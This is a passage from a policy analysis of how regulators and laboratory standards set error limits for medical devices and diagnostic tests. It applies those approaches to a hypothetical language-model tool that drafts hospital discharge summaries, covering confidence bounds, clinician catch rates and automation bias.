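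Clinical confirmation follows benchmarking, because a device may behave differently with real users. The FDA lists five ways to do it. In increasing order of rigour, they are a test on past patients' records, a shadow trial in which the device runs but nobody acts on its output, sessions with trained actors, clinicians' judgments of real cases, and a prospective study. Not every device would need a prospective study. The hospital could run a shadow trial in which the tool drafts summaries for a month while staff write their own, and graders then score both sets without knowing which came from the tool.

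Lenz notes that a maker derives its acceptance criteria from a specification of what the device should do, but the FDA doesn't discuss how to write one for a device whose outputs vary. She argues that this question should come before risk and testing. Covington adds that the FDA doesn't state what evidence each part of the grid would require. A maker that follows the FDA's paper closely would therefore know what to measure, but could only judge whether the result was good enough by comparing the device with clinicians.

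### The median clinician as the standard

According to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026), the FDA suggests two comparators for outputs with no single correct answer: a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, and "a median clinician in practice".

An expert panel can supply the correct answers for testing a device, and the median clinician's score can supply the pass mark. Suppose a panel agrees on the right advice in 100 cases and a device matches it in 88. Somebody still has to decide whether 88 is enough. If the median clinician, working alone, also matches the panel in 88 cases, the device is as good as ordinary practice, and the FDA can set the limit at 88 without having to invent a number.

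The median error rate can differ a lot from the average. Suppose nine clinicians write equal shares of the hospital's summaries, with major error rates of 0.3%, 0.4%, 0.5%, 0.5%, 0.6%, 0.8%, 1.2%, 1.7% and 3.0%. The average is 1%, or the usual 100 faulty summaries a month, but the median is 0.6%. A tool with an error rate of 0.8% would fail the median standard, although using it for every summary would cut the faulty ones from 100 to 80 a month. Where a few people make most of the errors, the median standard is stricter than present practice. It could also keep out a tool that would most benefit the patients of the weakest clinicians.

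DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports that the FDA asks whether to compare a device with generalists or specialists. A skin-reading tool might be more accurate than most family doctors but less accurate than most dermatologists. The fairest comparison probably depends on who would otherwise see the patient. According to a client note from the law firm WSGR, the FDA also asks whether to judge some devices against the care patients would likely get without them, which could be a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. The case for IDx-DR rests on this kind of comparison, which can justify a high error rate where care is scarce. The same device might be a poor choice in a city with plenty of specialists.

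DHInsights doubts that an average-clinician standard fits with legal liability or would reassure patients. Knowing that a device's overall record matches a typical doctor's does not help a patient it has harmed, but the same is true of patients harmed by doctors. A doctor with an excellent record can still be liable for one careless decision, and a standard for approving a device need not settle who pays when it fails. Patients' unease is harder to address, particularly if they expect a machine to be better than a person.

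A more serious difficulty is that clinicians make different mistakes from one another, while every copy of a device can make the same one. If one of the nine clinicians tends to overlook medicines listed in scanned letters, about a ninth of the summaries are at risk, but if the tool has that fault, every summary is at risk in every hospital that uses it. A device could match the median clinician's error rate and still concentrate the harm on one group of patients. But a developer can fix a repeated fault everywhere once it is found, while nobody can change the habits of thousands of doctors that way. A comparison with clinicians should cover the pattern of errors as well as the total. The FDA's elements on consistency and patient groups partly allow for this.

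WSGR notes that the FDA may evaluate the clinician and the device together, depending on the intended use. Such a test could fail a tool whose good drafts make clinicians careless and pass one whose mediocre drafts they correct thoroughly.

### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, a news item from the professional society for regulatory affairs, and their advice conflicts. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and model developers, supports the two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but says the FDA gives no consistent way to place a device on them. It argues that if a small difference in description leads to a large difference in requirements, makers will design around the boundary instead of the risk. It also wants the consequences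 axis to reflect whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it. It objects to treating patient-facing tools as riskier by default, while the FDA moves them up the scale because patients can't easily check what they read.

The Chamber also objects to the idea of competency because it fears that the word implies a general, human-like ability. It prefers tests of the specific tasks that a device has to do safely. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the FDA would test the finished device for its intended use and choose the elements to suit it. But the Chamber has a point about the exam analogy. Medical licensing relies partly on the assumption that someone who passes the exam can handle related problems that it left out, and that assumption is not safe for a language model that makes errors in unexpected places.

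Innolitics, by contrast, welcomes the clinician comparison and says it has long recommended it for generated text. The FDA concedes that clinical confirmation studies may not be large enough to prove effectiveness in the traditional way, and asks how to set their size. Innolitics proposes making the error rate the endpoint and choosing the sample size as makers do for sensitivity and specificity. Of the positions here, this comes closest to a numerical limit, but Innolitics sells such studies and so has a commercial interest in it. Innolitics also favours an approach the FDA is considering, in which the agency would accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards.

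### UpDoc and the part without a limit

The FDA cleared UpDoc (K253281) in December 2025, before any of these questions had been answered. UpDoc has a conversational interface and helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. A clinician sets the treatment plan, including the doses and the rules for adjusting them. The patient reports blood glucose, meals and symptoms to an app by typing or talking, and the app gives instructions.

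The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* marks clinical studies as "not applicable". The predicate was d-Nav, an earlier insulin system with the same intended use and users, and the table of differences lists only the types of insulin that each supports. The company submitted software documentation and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely. The dosing follows fixed rules, so the same readings always produce the same dose. The FDA accepted the dosing based on the predicate and did not have to set a limit on how often conversations may go wrong.

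The FDA also approved in advance a list of changes that UpDoc may make, such as adding languages, insulin products and ways of entering data. Every change must pass all of the company's software tests and leave the dosing logic deterministic. Data that the app imports from another source, such as a glucose monitor, must match manual entries with "zero tolerance for deviation", and unit conversions must contain no errors.

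A limit of zero errors makes sense for copying a number from one program to another, because ordinary code either does it correctly or has a fault that a programmer can find. It would be unworkable for understanding speech. Suppose a patient says that her glucose is 62, which is dangerously low, and the app records 162. The dosing rules would then be applied correctly to the wrong number and may produce advice to take more insulin. The app may have safeguards, such as reading the number back to her, but the summary gives no error rate or limit for such mistakes. It refers to a "Conversation Service" but never mentions a language model.

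Sources disagree on whether UpDoc is a generative device. Innolitics describes it as a narrow, clinician-supervised language model function that the FDA has cleared, but months after the clearance, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative device. Both may be right by their own definitions. For its 2024 committee, the FDA counted a device as generative only if the generative part was integral to its output or function, and it may regard UpDoc's conversation as a way of entering data into a conventional calculator.

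The design is still sensible. The hospital could adopt it by using ordinary code to copy the medicine list straight from the prescribing system and having the generative model write only the narrative. It could then require an exact match for the list, where errors do the most harm. The narrative would need its own error limit.

### Thresholds and zones in Britain

The MHRA has come closer than the FDA to discussing a numerical limit. In February 2025, it held a workshop on hallucinations with clinicians, researchers, companies and other public bodies. Participants stressed the need to define thresholds for acceptable hallucination, such as a percentage rate, which could be set before approval and used afterwards to detect changes. They proposed no figure, and the MHRA's report on the workshop is not formal policy. Participants regarded ISO 14971 as a useful foundation but wanted guidance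 on how to judge the seriousness and frequency of hallucinations. They also pointed out that current risk frameworks ignore how easily users can detect them.

Some participants proposed sorting uses into three zones. In "No-Go Areas", where errors could be severe, a language model should not be used without human oversight. "Caution Zones" include clinical documentation and summarisation, so the hospital's tool would belong there, with clinicians monitoring it closely. "Safe Zones" cover administrative support, help with research and patient engagement.

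The last example is hard to reconcile with the FDA's thinking, because a chatbot that reminds patients of appointments and one that answers their questions about symptoms could both count as patient engagement. Zones also determine who must supervise a system, but not how often it may fail. A tool in a "Caution Zone" would need the same supervision whether its error rate was 1% or 20%, although at 20% the supervisors would have 20 times as many errors to find.

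The MHRA expects the workshop's findings to inform the National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which it set up in 2025 to advise on a new framework. The commission opened a public call for evidence that December.

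## Limits set as fixed numbers: diagnostic test standards

US rules for glucose sensors and medical laboratories set numerical requirements, as do health agencies' minimum standards for Covid-19 tests. Together they show what a regulator needs before it can set a numerical limit.

### Glucose sensors

A continuous glucose monitor is a sensor worn by people with diabetes. It estimates their blood glucose every few minutes, and some models send the readings to a pump that calculates the insulin dose. If a reading is higher than the person's true glucose, they may get too much insulin, and their glucose can fall far enough to cause a seizure or death. In 2018, at the request of the manufacturer Dexcom, the FDA created a category for sensors that can feed such pumps. The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) contains the accuracy limits.

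The maker has to compare the sensor's readings with blood samples taken at the same time. A laboratory measures the samples by a method that the FDA accepts and that is traceable to a higher standard, such as an internationally recognised reference material. The sensor then has to meet all of these limits in adults:

| Sensor reading (mg/dL) | How close to the blood value | Share of readings that must be this close |
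|---|---|---|
| Below 70 (low) | Within 15 mg/dL | More than 85% |
| Below 70 (low) | Within 40 mg/dL | More than 98% |
| 70 to 180 | Within 15% | More than 70% |
| 70 to 180 | Within 40% | More than 99% |
| Above 180 (high) | Within 15% | More than 80% |
| Above 180 (high) | Within 40% | More than 99% |
| All readings | Within 20% | More than 87% |

A limit on the average error would be simpler but would treat very different sensors alike. A sensor that is always 10% out has an average error of 10%, and so does one that is exactly right nine times out of ten and 100% out the tenth time. The first meets every percentage limit in the table, while the second fails the 40% limits by a wide margin. The FDA's limits allow many small errors but very few large ones. If a sensor reports every five minutes and all 288 of a day's readings are in the middle range, up to 86 may be more than 15% out,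 but no more than two may be more than 40% out.

The percentages in the table apply to the lower confidence bound, which is the lowest true share that is plausible given the results, not to the share measured in the study. Suppose 176 of 200 low readings, or 88%, are within 15 mg/dL. The lower bound is about 84%, so the sensor fails the 85% limit. With 880 of 1,000 readings, also 88%, the bound is about 86% and the sensor passes. Both bounds assume that the readings are independent. Readings from one person's sensor are not, so a real study needs more of them. The retinal screening trial passed on its measured sensitivity but would have failed under this rule.

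Two further rules allow no exceptions. When the sensor reads below 70, the matching blood value may not be above 180, and when it reads above 180, the blood value may not be below 70. Someone whose sensor shows 200 while their blood is at 60 might take insulin when they urgently need sugar. The FDA also allows no more than 1% of readings to show glucose rising by more than 1 mg/dL a minute while it is really falling by more than 2, and the same limit applies in reverse.

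More readings help a good sensor meet the percentage limits, because the confidence bound moves closer to the measured share. But each extra reading is also another chance to break a rule that forbids even one bad result, so a maker might prefer a smaller study. If the study is too small, though, the sensor will fail the percentage limits.

The FDA also requires that the sensor have no clinically significant gaps in its data. Otherwise a maker could improve its accuracy figures by programming the sensor to withhold doubtful readings, much as a drafting tool can avoid hallucinations by leaving things out.

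Later sensors can reach the market through the 510(k) procedure but must meet the same figures, so the limit can't drift from one device to the next.

### Laboratories

The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) govern US laboratories that test patients' samples. For many tests, a laboratory must take part in proficiency testing, in which an outside programme sends it samples with undisclosed values and grades its answers. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the scheme, has revised the grading limits. Miller, writing in a laboratory trade magazine, calls this the first major update since 1992. The revised limits took effect in July 2024, and CMS (2023) set 1 January 2025 as the implementation date.

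Under US federal regulations (eCFR), a laboratory's glucose result must be within 8% of the target value or within 6 mg/dL, whichever is greater. ACHC's *CMS Changes to Proficiency Testing* (2024) shows that two large testing programmes had previously used 10%. Below 75 mg/dL, the fixed amount allows a larger error than the percentage. CMS (2022) explains that a percentage limit can be too strict at low concentrations, either because laboratories can't meet it or because patient care doesn't need such precision.

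The tolerance varies a lot between substances, with haemoglobin required to be within 4% and testosterone within 30%. CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention based the limits on empirical data and clinical relevance, according to the Federal Register's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022), and testing programmes tested the proposed limits on real results. The limits therefore reflect what laboratories can do as well as what patients need. They also depend on how a result is used. A laboratory's glucose result has to be within 8%, while a wearable sensor may often be 15% out, because the sensor gives a reading every few minutes and the laboratory may give one a year.

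A programme needs a correct answer to grade a sample. For most tests, it uses the answer given by at least 80% of ten or more referee laboratories, or by at least 80% of all participating laboratories. If neither group reaches 80% agreement, the programme may leave the sample ungraded.

Most proficiency testing programmes send laboratories five samples of each kind three times a year. For most substances, a laboratory needs to get four out of five correct (80%), according to the eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty*. If it falls short, it has to correct the problem and keep a record of the correction for two years. Failing two rounds in a row, or two out of three, counts as "unsuccessful performance".

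With five samples per round, the 80% pass mark allows a laboratory one wrong result. It does not mean that CMS accepts one wrong result in five for patients. The scheme can find laboratories with serious faults, but it can't measure a laboratory's error rate. A laboratory that gets 90% of its results right would pass a given round about 92% of the time. One that gets only 80% right would still pass about 74% of the time, and would have only about a 17% chance of failing at least two rounds in a year.

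The pass mark is 100% for blood group, for compatibility between donor and patient, and for detecting unexpected antibodies, because the wrong blood can kill. The pass mark for detecting unexpected antibodies used to be 80%, according to FindLaw's copy of the old text, and identifying which antibody is present still needs only 80%. A 100% pass mark does not guarantee a zero error rate, because a laboratory that gets 1% of blood groups wrong would still get all five test samples right 95% of the time.

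CLIA's test for reading Pap smears, which screen for cervical cancer, is the closest to the hospital's problem because the answer depends on a person's judgment. Staff examine ten slides and put each into one of four categories: unsatisfactory, normal, low-grade lesion, and high-grade lesion or cancer. Three pathologists must have agreed on the right answer for each slide, and a biopsy must have confirmed any precancer or cancer. A correct answer earns ten points, and the pass mark is 90%. A pathologist whose only mistake is calling a normal slide cancerous loses ten points and passes with 90, but one whose only mistake is calling a cancer normal loses 15 points and fails with 85. CLIA thus limits serious mistakes more tightly than less serious ones within a single score, and correct answers on the other slides can't make up for a missed cancer.

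An organisation can also be stricter than the law. The College of American Pathologists (CAP), which accredits laboratories, requires results for haemoglobin A1c, a measure of long-term glucose, to be within 6% of the target, while CLIA allows 8%. CAP has graded laboratories against both figures since 2025.

### Covid-19 tests

Early in the pandemic, laboratories diagnosed Covid-19 with PCR tests, which detect the virus's genetic material. These tests are accurate, but people could wait days for a result. Antigen tests, which detect the virus's proteins, are cheaper, work without a laboratory and give an answer in minutes, but they miss more infections.

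In July 2020, the FDA recommended that tests sold without a prescription give a positive result for at least 90% of people who tested positive by PCR and a negative result for at least 99% of those who tested negative, according to MLO's *FDA posts template on COVID-19 tests performed outside healthcare settings*. The FDA calls these figures positive and negative agreement instead of sensitivity and specificity because PCR can also be wrong. G2 Intelligence's *FDA Offers New Guidance on Validating SARS-CoV-2 Tests in “Non-Laboratory” Settings* reports 80% positive agreement as the figure for prescription tests.

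The FDA later lowered its figures for non-prescription tests to 80% and 98%, as its template for home tests shows. In return, a negative result from any test with less than 95% positive agreement counts only as presumptive. The FDA's *Supplemental Template for Developers of Molecular and Antigen Diagnostic COVID-19 Tests* also let makers sell tests for screening people without symptoms before they had studied the tests in such people. Makers had to tell users to test twice over three days, and they had to run the missing study afterwards or risk losing the authorisation.

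Testing twice helps less than simple arithmetic suggests. An antigen test that the FDA cleared in June 2025 found 86.9% of infections in people with symptoms, according to Innolitics' *K250273*, a consultancy's copy of the FDA's record. If its misses were random, two tests would find about 98%, but data on repeat testing show 92.2%. The 86.9% and 92.2% figures come from different groups of people, but we would expect a result below 98% anyway, since a person with too little virus for one test to detect may still have too little for the next.

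The emergency minimums also rested on small studies. The FDA's *Template for Developers of Antigen Tests* asked for at least 30 infected and 30 uninfected samples. A test that found 24 of 30 infections would meet the 80% minimum, although its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 61% to 92%. For repeat testing, the FDA also wanted the lower end of the range to be at least 70%. To meet this, a test had to find at least 26 or 27 of the 30 infections, depending on how the range was calculated.

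The World Health Organization (WHO) set a minimum of 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity for COVID-19 antigen tests. WHO's *TPP*, a description of the test it wanted, lists these as acceptable, and 90% and more than 97% as preferred. The minimum applies where laboratory tests are unavailable or too slow to be useful. WHO's *Antigen-detection in the diagnosis of SARS-CoV-2 infection* (2021) argues that more testing with a less accurate test does more good than no testing, or than accurate results that arrive too late to stop someone spreading the virus. Missed infections also do less harm than the sensitivity figure suggests, because antigen tests mostly miss people with little virus, who are less likely to infect others.

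WHO expected antigen tests to perform worse in practice, possibly missing 25% to 50% of the infections that a laboratory test would find. The effect of errors also depends on how common infection is among the people tested. Suppose 10,000 people take a test that just meets WHO's minimum. If 5% of them are infected, the test finds 400 of the 500 infections and wrongly flags 285 uninfected people, so most positive results are right. If only 0.1% are infected, it finds 8 of the 10 infections and wrongly flags about 300 people, so about 97% of positive results are wrong. WHO therefore advised using antigen tests mainly where at least 5% of people were infected.

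### Whether the conditions hold for discharge summaries

All these limits rely on a reference that the people involved accept as correct. A hospital can check the doses in a discharge summary against its prescribing system, and any two people who do this will agree on whether they match. The system is a weaker reference than a laboratory method because the record itself may be wrong. If a patient stopped taking a medicine months ago and nobody updated the record, a draft that lists it matches the record but misleads the family doctor. The same problem arises when a nurse has typed "reacts to penicillin" in a note but left the allergy field blank. For these fields, a fixed limit would cover copying mistakes but not mistakes in the record.

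The narrative has no such reference. The hospital could borrow CLIA's method, ask ten clinicians whether a draft leaves out anything major, and grade only the drafts on which at least eight agree. But the drafts it dropped would mostly be the hard ones, such as those for long stays with several illnesses, where the tool probably makes most of its errors. A laboratory programme loses little when it drops an occasional sample. The hospital would have to report how many drafts it had dropped, and a high number would mean the limit covered only the easy cases.

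Tests also have a narrow range of possible answers. A glucose reading can be too high, too low or missing, so the FDA could list the dangerous combinations in advance. A dose is nearly as simple, since it consists of a drug, an amount, a unit and a frequency. A narrative can go wrong in ways nobody thought to list, such as recording his wife's stroke as the patient's own or describing an operation that the surgeon cancelled. The FDA also requires a sensor study to cover the device's whole measuring range, and patient histories have no equivalent range.

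The size of a glucose error is a reasonable guide to the harm it could do, so the FDA can set a limit in mg/dL. When the tool copies a dose, any mismatch is an error, so the hospital needs no tolerance and only has to decide which medicines matter most. The harm from an omission in the narrative depends on the patient. Leaving out that someone lives alone may not matter for a healthy man of 30, but it could be dangerous for a woman of 90 with a broken hip. Graders can judge each case, as the pathologists do with Pap smears, but the hospital can't define the harm in advance except in a general phrase such as "could change a decision".

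A strict limit on a rare error is only useful if someone can check enough cases. Sensors produce readings constantly, so a study can collect thousands. Ordinary code can compare the doses in all 10,000 of the hospital's monthly drafts with the prescribing system, so a limit of one wrong dose in 10,000 drafts is practical to check. But someone has to read the narrative to check it. If a clinician took ten minutes to compare each narrative with the patient's record, checking 3,000 would take 500 hours, and finding no errors would only show that the true rate was probably below 0.1%.

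CLIA checks every laboratory because one laboratory can get good results from an analyser and another can get poor ones. The hospital's tool can also vary in accuracy between hospitals, because they keep their records differently. Software is easier to recheck than a laboratory. The hospital could run the tool every week on 200 old records with known medicine lists, many more than CLIA's five samples. People would still need to grade the narratives each time, and the hospital would need to change the records now and then so that the developer couldn't tune the tool to them.

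### What the hospital can borrow

A fixed number would work for the doses and, with some care, for the allergies. The narrative meets too few of the conditions for a limit as exact as the FDA's, but the hospital can still copy the way the FDA writes its limits. An illustrative set might look like this:

| Kind of error | Illustrative limit |
|---|---|
| Any error, including minor ones | Upper bound below 10% of drafts |
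| Any major error | Upper bound below 1% of drafts |
| Any error in the medicine list | Upper bound below 0.2% of drafts |
| An error on a short list of the most dangerous | None |

The hospital counts errors, while the FDA counts accurate readings, so the hospital needs the upper confidence bound instead of the lower one. A tool that made three major errors in 300 drafts would fail, but one that made three in about 780 would pass. A tool with a true rate exactly at the 1% limit would nearly always fail, so the developer has to do clearly better than the limit. Uncertainty from a small sample also counts against the tool.

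The short list could include a missing blood thinner, a known allergy that the draft reports as "none", a dose ten times too high, and details from another patient's record. Even if a test of 780 drafts found none of these errors, the true rate could still be nearly 0.4%, or 38 drafts a month. A test before purchase is therefore not enough, and the hospital should have ordinary code check every draft for these errors before a clinician sees it. A draft that says "medicine list unavailable" should also count as an error, but a less serious one than a wrong list. CLIA scores Pap smear tests in a similar way, since calling a cancer slide unsatisfactory earns no points but avoids the penalty for calling it normal.

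Code can compare a list with a database, but it can't detect that a narrative describes the wrong operation or omits the reason a doctor stopped a treatment. The hospital depends on the clinician who signs the summary to find those errors.

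## Limits replaced by human review: clinical decision support

Some regulators set no error limit for advice that a professional will check before acting on it. This approach is most developed for clinical decision support software, such as programs that warn a doctor when two medicines interact.

### The American exemption

In 2016, Congress exempted some of this software from device rules through the 21st Century Cures Act, which added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A product qualifies if its maker intends it:

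1. not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor;
2. to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines;
3. to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease;
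4. to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

Software must meet all four criteria to avoid being regulated as a device. *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the agency's guidance by the consultancy Innolitics, shows how the FDA applies them. A single laboratory glucose result counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor is a pattern, so software that analyses the stream remains a device. Software that advises patients or their carers also remains a device.

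The fourth criterion takes the place of an error limit. It concerns what the software allows a clinician to do, so a maker can meet it even if clinicians routinely accept the advice without checking. None of the criteria concerns how often the advice is wrong. The FDA does recommend that makers describe their data, give the results of any validation studies and alert users to missing or corrupted inputs. Clinicians must then judge whether those results are good enough, usually without the time or training to do so.

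The FDA issued its final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 29 January 2026, replacing its 6 January revision. Under the 2022 guidance, software generally had to offer a list of options to avoid being classed as a device. The FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against software that recommends a single option, such as a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and history, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

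Law firms describe this change differently. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) treats software with a single recommendation as potentially exempt. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA has not changed its reading of the law and has only chosen not to enforce it. The transcript supports Covington's account, so the FDA could resume enforcement without any action by Congress. Covington also notes that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". The change may also weaken review, since a clinician can accept a single answer with one click, without the thought needed to choose from a list.

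The FDA still excludes software for urgent decisions. A tool that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke can benefit from the new policy, but one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours can't. The FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry has no time to review the basis for the advice. It connects this with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine did not mention it. Cooley criticises the FDA for supporting this concern with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. This is weak support, but later systematic reviews have also found automation bias in clinical decision support.

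The FDA has said little about how generative systems could meet the fourth criterion. Covington says the guidance doesn't address AI, and the transcript mentions it only in passing, as one of the methods a maker might describe to users. A conventional tool can show the rule it applied and the patient data that triggered it. A language model can write a persuasive explanation that doesn't reflect how it produced its advice. Links to guidelines help a clinician check what the model wrote, but they don't show what it missed in the patient's record.

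The hospital's drafting tool would probably count as administrative support, which, Covington notes, doesn't need to meet the four criteria. Even if the FDA treated it as decision support, it might still be exempt, because one of the guidance's examples of exempt software gathers care instructions, medication needs and follow-up to help a professional assemble discharge papers. In its comments on the FDA's August 2026 paper, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the agency not to call software a "device" if it falls outside the legal definition. If the FDA agrees, the paper's ten benchmarking elements would not apply to the hospital's tool.

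### The British approach

Britain reached a similar position in July 2026 on AI scribes (ambient voice technology), which record consultations and write them up. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) includes an example very close to the hospital's tool, in which software that drafts a discharge summary from the patient's record for a clinician to review and edit is not a medical device. The software becomes one if it also suggests diagnoses, or if it saves notes and orders tests without a clinician's review. Even a simple scribe becomes a device if its maker advertises that it guides diagnosis and improves patient outcomes.

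The MHRA decides whether a scribe counts as a medical device by the purpose its maker states, so a scribe that makes a major error in one summary in ten can fall outside device rules as easily as one that does so in one in a thousand. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects that scribes do more than transcribe, because they select what is important enough to include. The college expects responsibility for errors to fall more heavily on individual clinicians and on trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals. In BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, doctors and patient advocates complain that the ruling relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess.

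The ruling may remove less protection than these objections suggest. Scribe suppliers previously had to register their products as Class I devices to join an NHS supplier list, but only Class IIa and above need certification by an outside body.

NHS safety standards still apply to software that is not a medical device. DCB0129 covers manufacturers, and DCB0160 covers organisations that deploy the software. Both involve a clinical safety officer, a hazard log and a written safety case. According to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, DCB0129 requires suppliers to reduce clinical risks to "an acceptable level". Like ISO 14971, it does not specify how many errors that level allows.

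The current versions of NHS England's clinical risk management standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, date from 2018. NHS England calls them mandatory, but its supporting document, *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* (2026), explains that organisations must "have regard to" them, a weaker duty than compliance. Recent changes in the law would allow new versions to bind both care organisations and IT suppliers. Focus groups in 2025 told NHS England that the standards lack rules for governing AI and that checks on compliance are insufficient. From 29 June to 11 September 2026, NHS England consulted on revising both standards, according to the same document.

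For scribes, NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, now in its third version, requires users to review and approve outputs before anyone acts on them. It advises organisations to ask suppliers for evidence on errors and omissions, audit clinical documents regularly and collect their own monitoring data instead of relying on the manufacturer's. It names automation bias as a risk but sets no accuracy figure. The supplier list doesn't provide one either, because suppliers certify themselves and NHS England only checks that their submissions are complete.

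NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to NHS leaders co-signed by the MHRA, makes users responsible for validating anything an AI scribe generates before they rely on it. It also asks boards to consider automation bias. A trust could therefore comply with all this guidance without knowing how many errors its clinicians miss.

### Errors that remain after review

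The rate of errors left after review is the residual error rate:

residual error rate = draft error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose 2.5% of the hospital's drafts, or 250 a month, contain a major error. If clinicians catch 60% of these, 100 faulty summaries go out each month, or 1% of the total. If they catch 30%, 175 go out, or 1.75%. The tool is the same in both cases, but only the first meets the hospital's limit of 1%, the staff's error rate before the tool arrived.

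The formula also gives the catch rate that clinicians need in order to meet that limit:

| Drafts with a major error | Catch rate needed for a 1% residual rate |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | 33% |
| 2.5% | 60% |
| 5% | 80% |
| 10% | 90% |

Reviewers can also introduce errors, for example by changing a correct dose to a wrong one. If clinicians introduce errors into 0.2% of the correct drafts, the residual error rate in the first case rises from 1% to about 1.2%, which exceeds the hospital's limit.

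A single catch rate can also mislead because some errors are easier to see than others. Suppose that 150 of the 250 faulty drafts contain a visible mistake, such as an implausible dose, and the other 100 omit something. Clinicians catch 80% of the visible mistakes and 30% of the omissions. Overall they catch 150 of 250, or 60%, but 70 of the 100 faulty summaries that go out contain omissions.

Suppose an update removes 100 of the visible mistakes. The draft error rate falls to 1.5%, and a manager who still assumes a 60% catch rate would expect 60 faulty summaries a month to get past review. The real number is 80, because most of the remaining errors are the kind that clinicians tend to miss. The catch rate has dropped to 47%, although the clinicians are reading as carefully as before. A hospital therefore needs to measure its catch rate again whenever the tool changes.

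### How often people catch wrong advice

*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) summarises an experiment by Kücking and colleagues on the effects of correct and incorrect AI advice in wound care. The researchers asked 223 physicians and nurses to judge whether wounds showed maceration, which is skin damage from moisture, and gave them AI recommendations. Correct recommendations raised the odds of a correct decision about tenfold, enough to take someone from being right half the time to about 91% of the time. Wrong recommendations significantly reduced accuracy. People with more work experience and those with formal qualifications were more often right.

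These results show that wrong advice can lead clinicians to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided, and that expertise helps prevent this. But they don't give a catch rate for discharge summaries. A clinician can form an opinion of a wound by looking at it, but to find an omission in a summary, they have to know or look up what should be there.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by OpenAI and Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, reports on a study in which an AI tool checked clinicians' work. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, and independent physicians rated visits for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

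The Penda study is good evidence for using AI as a second reader, although OpenAI had an interest in the result. It is weak evidence that people can reliably check AI drafts, because Penda's clinicians formed their own view of the patient first. The hospital's clinicians start from the tool's text, so they may never think of anything it leaves out. The hospital could follow Penda's approach by having staff write the riskiest parts of a summary and using the tool to check them for mistakes.

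Tajima cites a randomised trial in which access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources. Clinicians can ignore a tool's good advice or follow its bad advice, and an average over both can show no effect.

People can also dismiss a computer's advice by habit. Prescribing systems have long interrupted doctors with drug-interaction alerts, an older form of decision support. Many were irrelevant to the patient, and doctors learned to click past them. Automation bias, the opposite failure, may have a similar cause. Dismissing an alert is usually right, and so is accepting a draft from a good system, so people can get used to doing either without looking.

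### A simulation of nurses

Tajima's own study is a computer simulation. No nurses took part. It estimates how accurate an AI adviser must be to keep errors below a chosen level, using a formula with the same structure as the one for residual errors:

error rate = reliance × (1 − accuracy)

Reliance is the probability that a person follows the AI, so one minus reliance serves as the catch rate. Tajima assumed that reliance depends on the AI's accuracy, the nurse's experience and the difficulty of the task. He simulated 10,000 decisions for each of 27 combinations of these factors.

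For novices doing difficult tasks, the simulated error rate was 41% when the AI was right half the time, 26.5% when it was 70% accurate and 9.4% when it was 90% accurate. The AI had to be at least 89% accurate to keep their error rate below 10%. For simple tasks done by nurses with ten years' experience, 81% accuracy was enough. In the worst case, novices followed the AI about 94% of the time, which amounts to catching about 6% of its errors.

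These figures are not standards for nursing. The estimated effect of accuracy on reliance comes from three experiments in which laypeople recruited online predicted whether people at a speed-dating event would want to meet again. Tajima based the effects of experience and difficulty on theory, not data. The experiments measured how often people agreed with the AI, which overstates how much they deferred to it, because some would have reached the same answer alone.

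Tajima also tested what happens when people are fallible on their own. In this version, someone who overrides the AI can still be wrong:

error rate = reliance × (1 − AI accuracy) + (1 − reliance) × (1 − human accuracy)

Experienced nurses doing simple tasks overrode a perfect AI's advice about 43% of the time. If their own judgment was right 80% of the time, 8.6% of decisions were wrong, and improving the AI could not reduce that error rate. For the hospital, the equivalent would be clinicians introducing errors when they edit correct drafts.

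### When a better tool gets less scrutiny

If a tool is nearly always right, the people checking it may pay less attention. Suppose each clinician signs 20 summaries a month. If 2.5% of drafts contain a major error, a clinician will receive one about every two months. At 0.5%, that falls to about one every ten months, and careful reading will usually seem like wasted effort.

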